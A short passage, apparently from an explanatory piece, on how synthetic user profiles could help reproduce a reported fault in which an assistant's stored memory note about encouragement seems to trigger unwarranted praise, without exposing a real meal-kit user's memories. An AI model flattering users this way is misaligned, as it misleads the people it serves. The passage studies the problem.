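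Neither kind of profile can show what happened in one user's account, so they can't replace a snapshot when the dispute is about a single reply. They are more useful after someone has confirmed such a report, when the developer could write a set of synthetic profiles that share the suspected cause, such as a note about encouragement, but differ in everything else. If the praise returned with most of them, other researchers could study the fault without reading the meal-kit user's memories.
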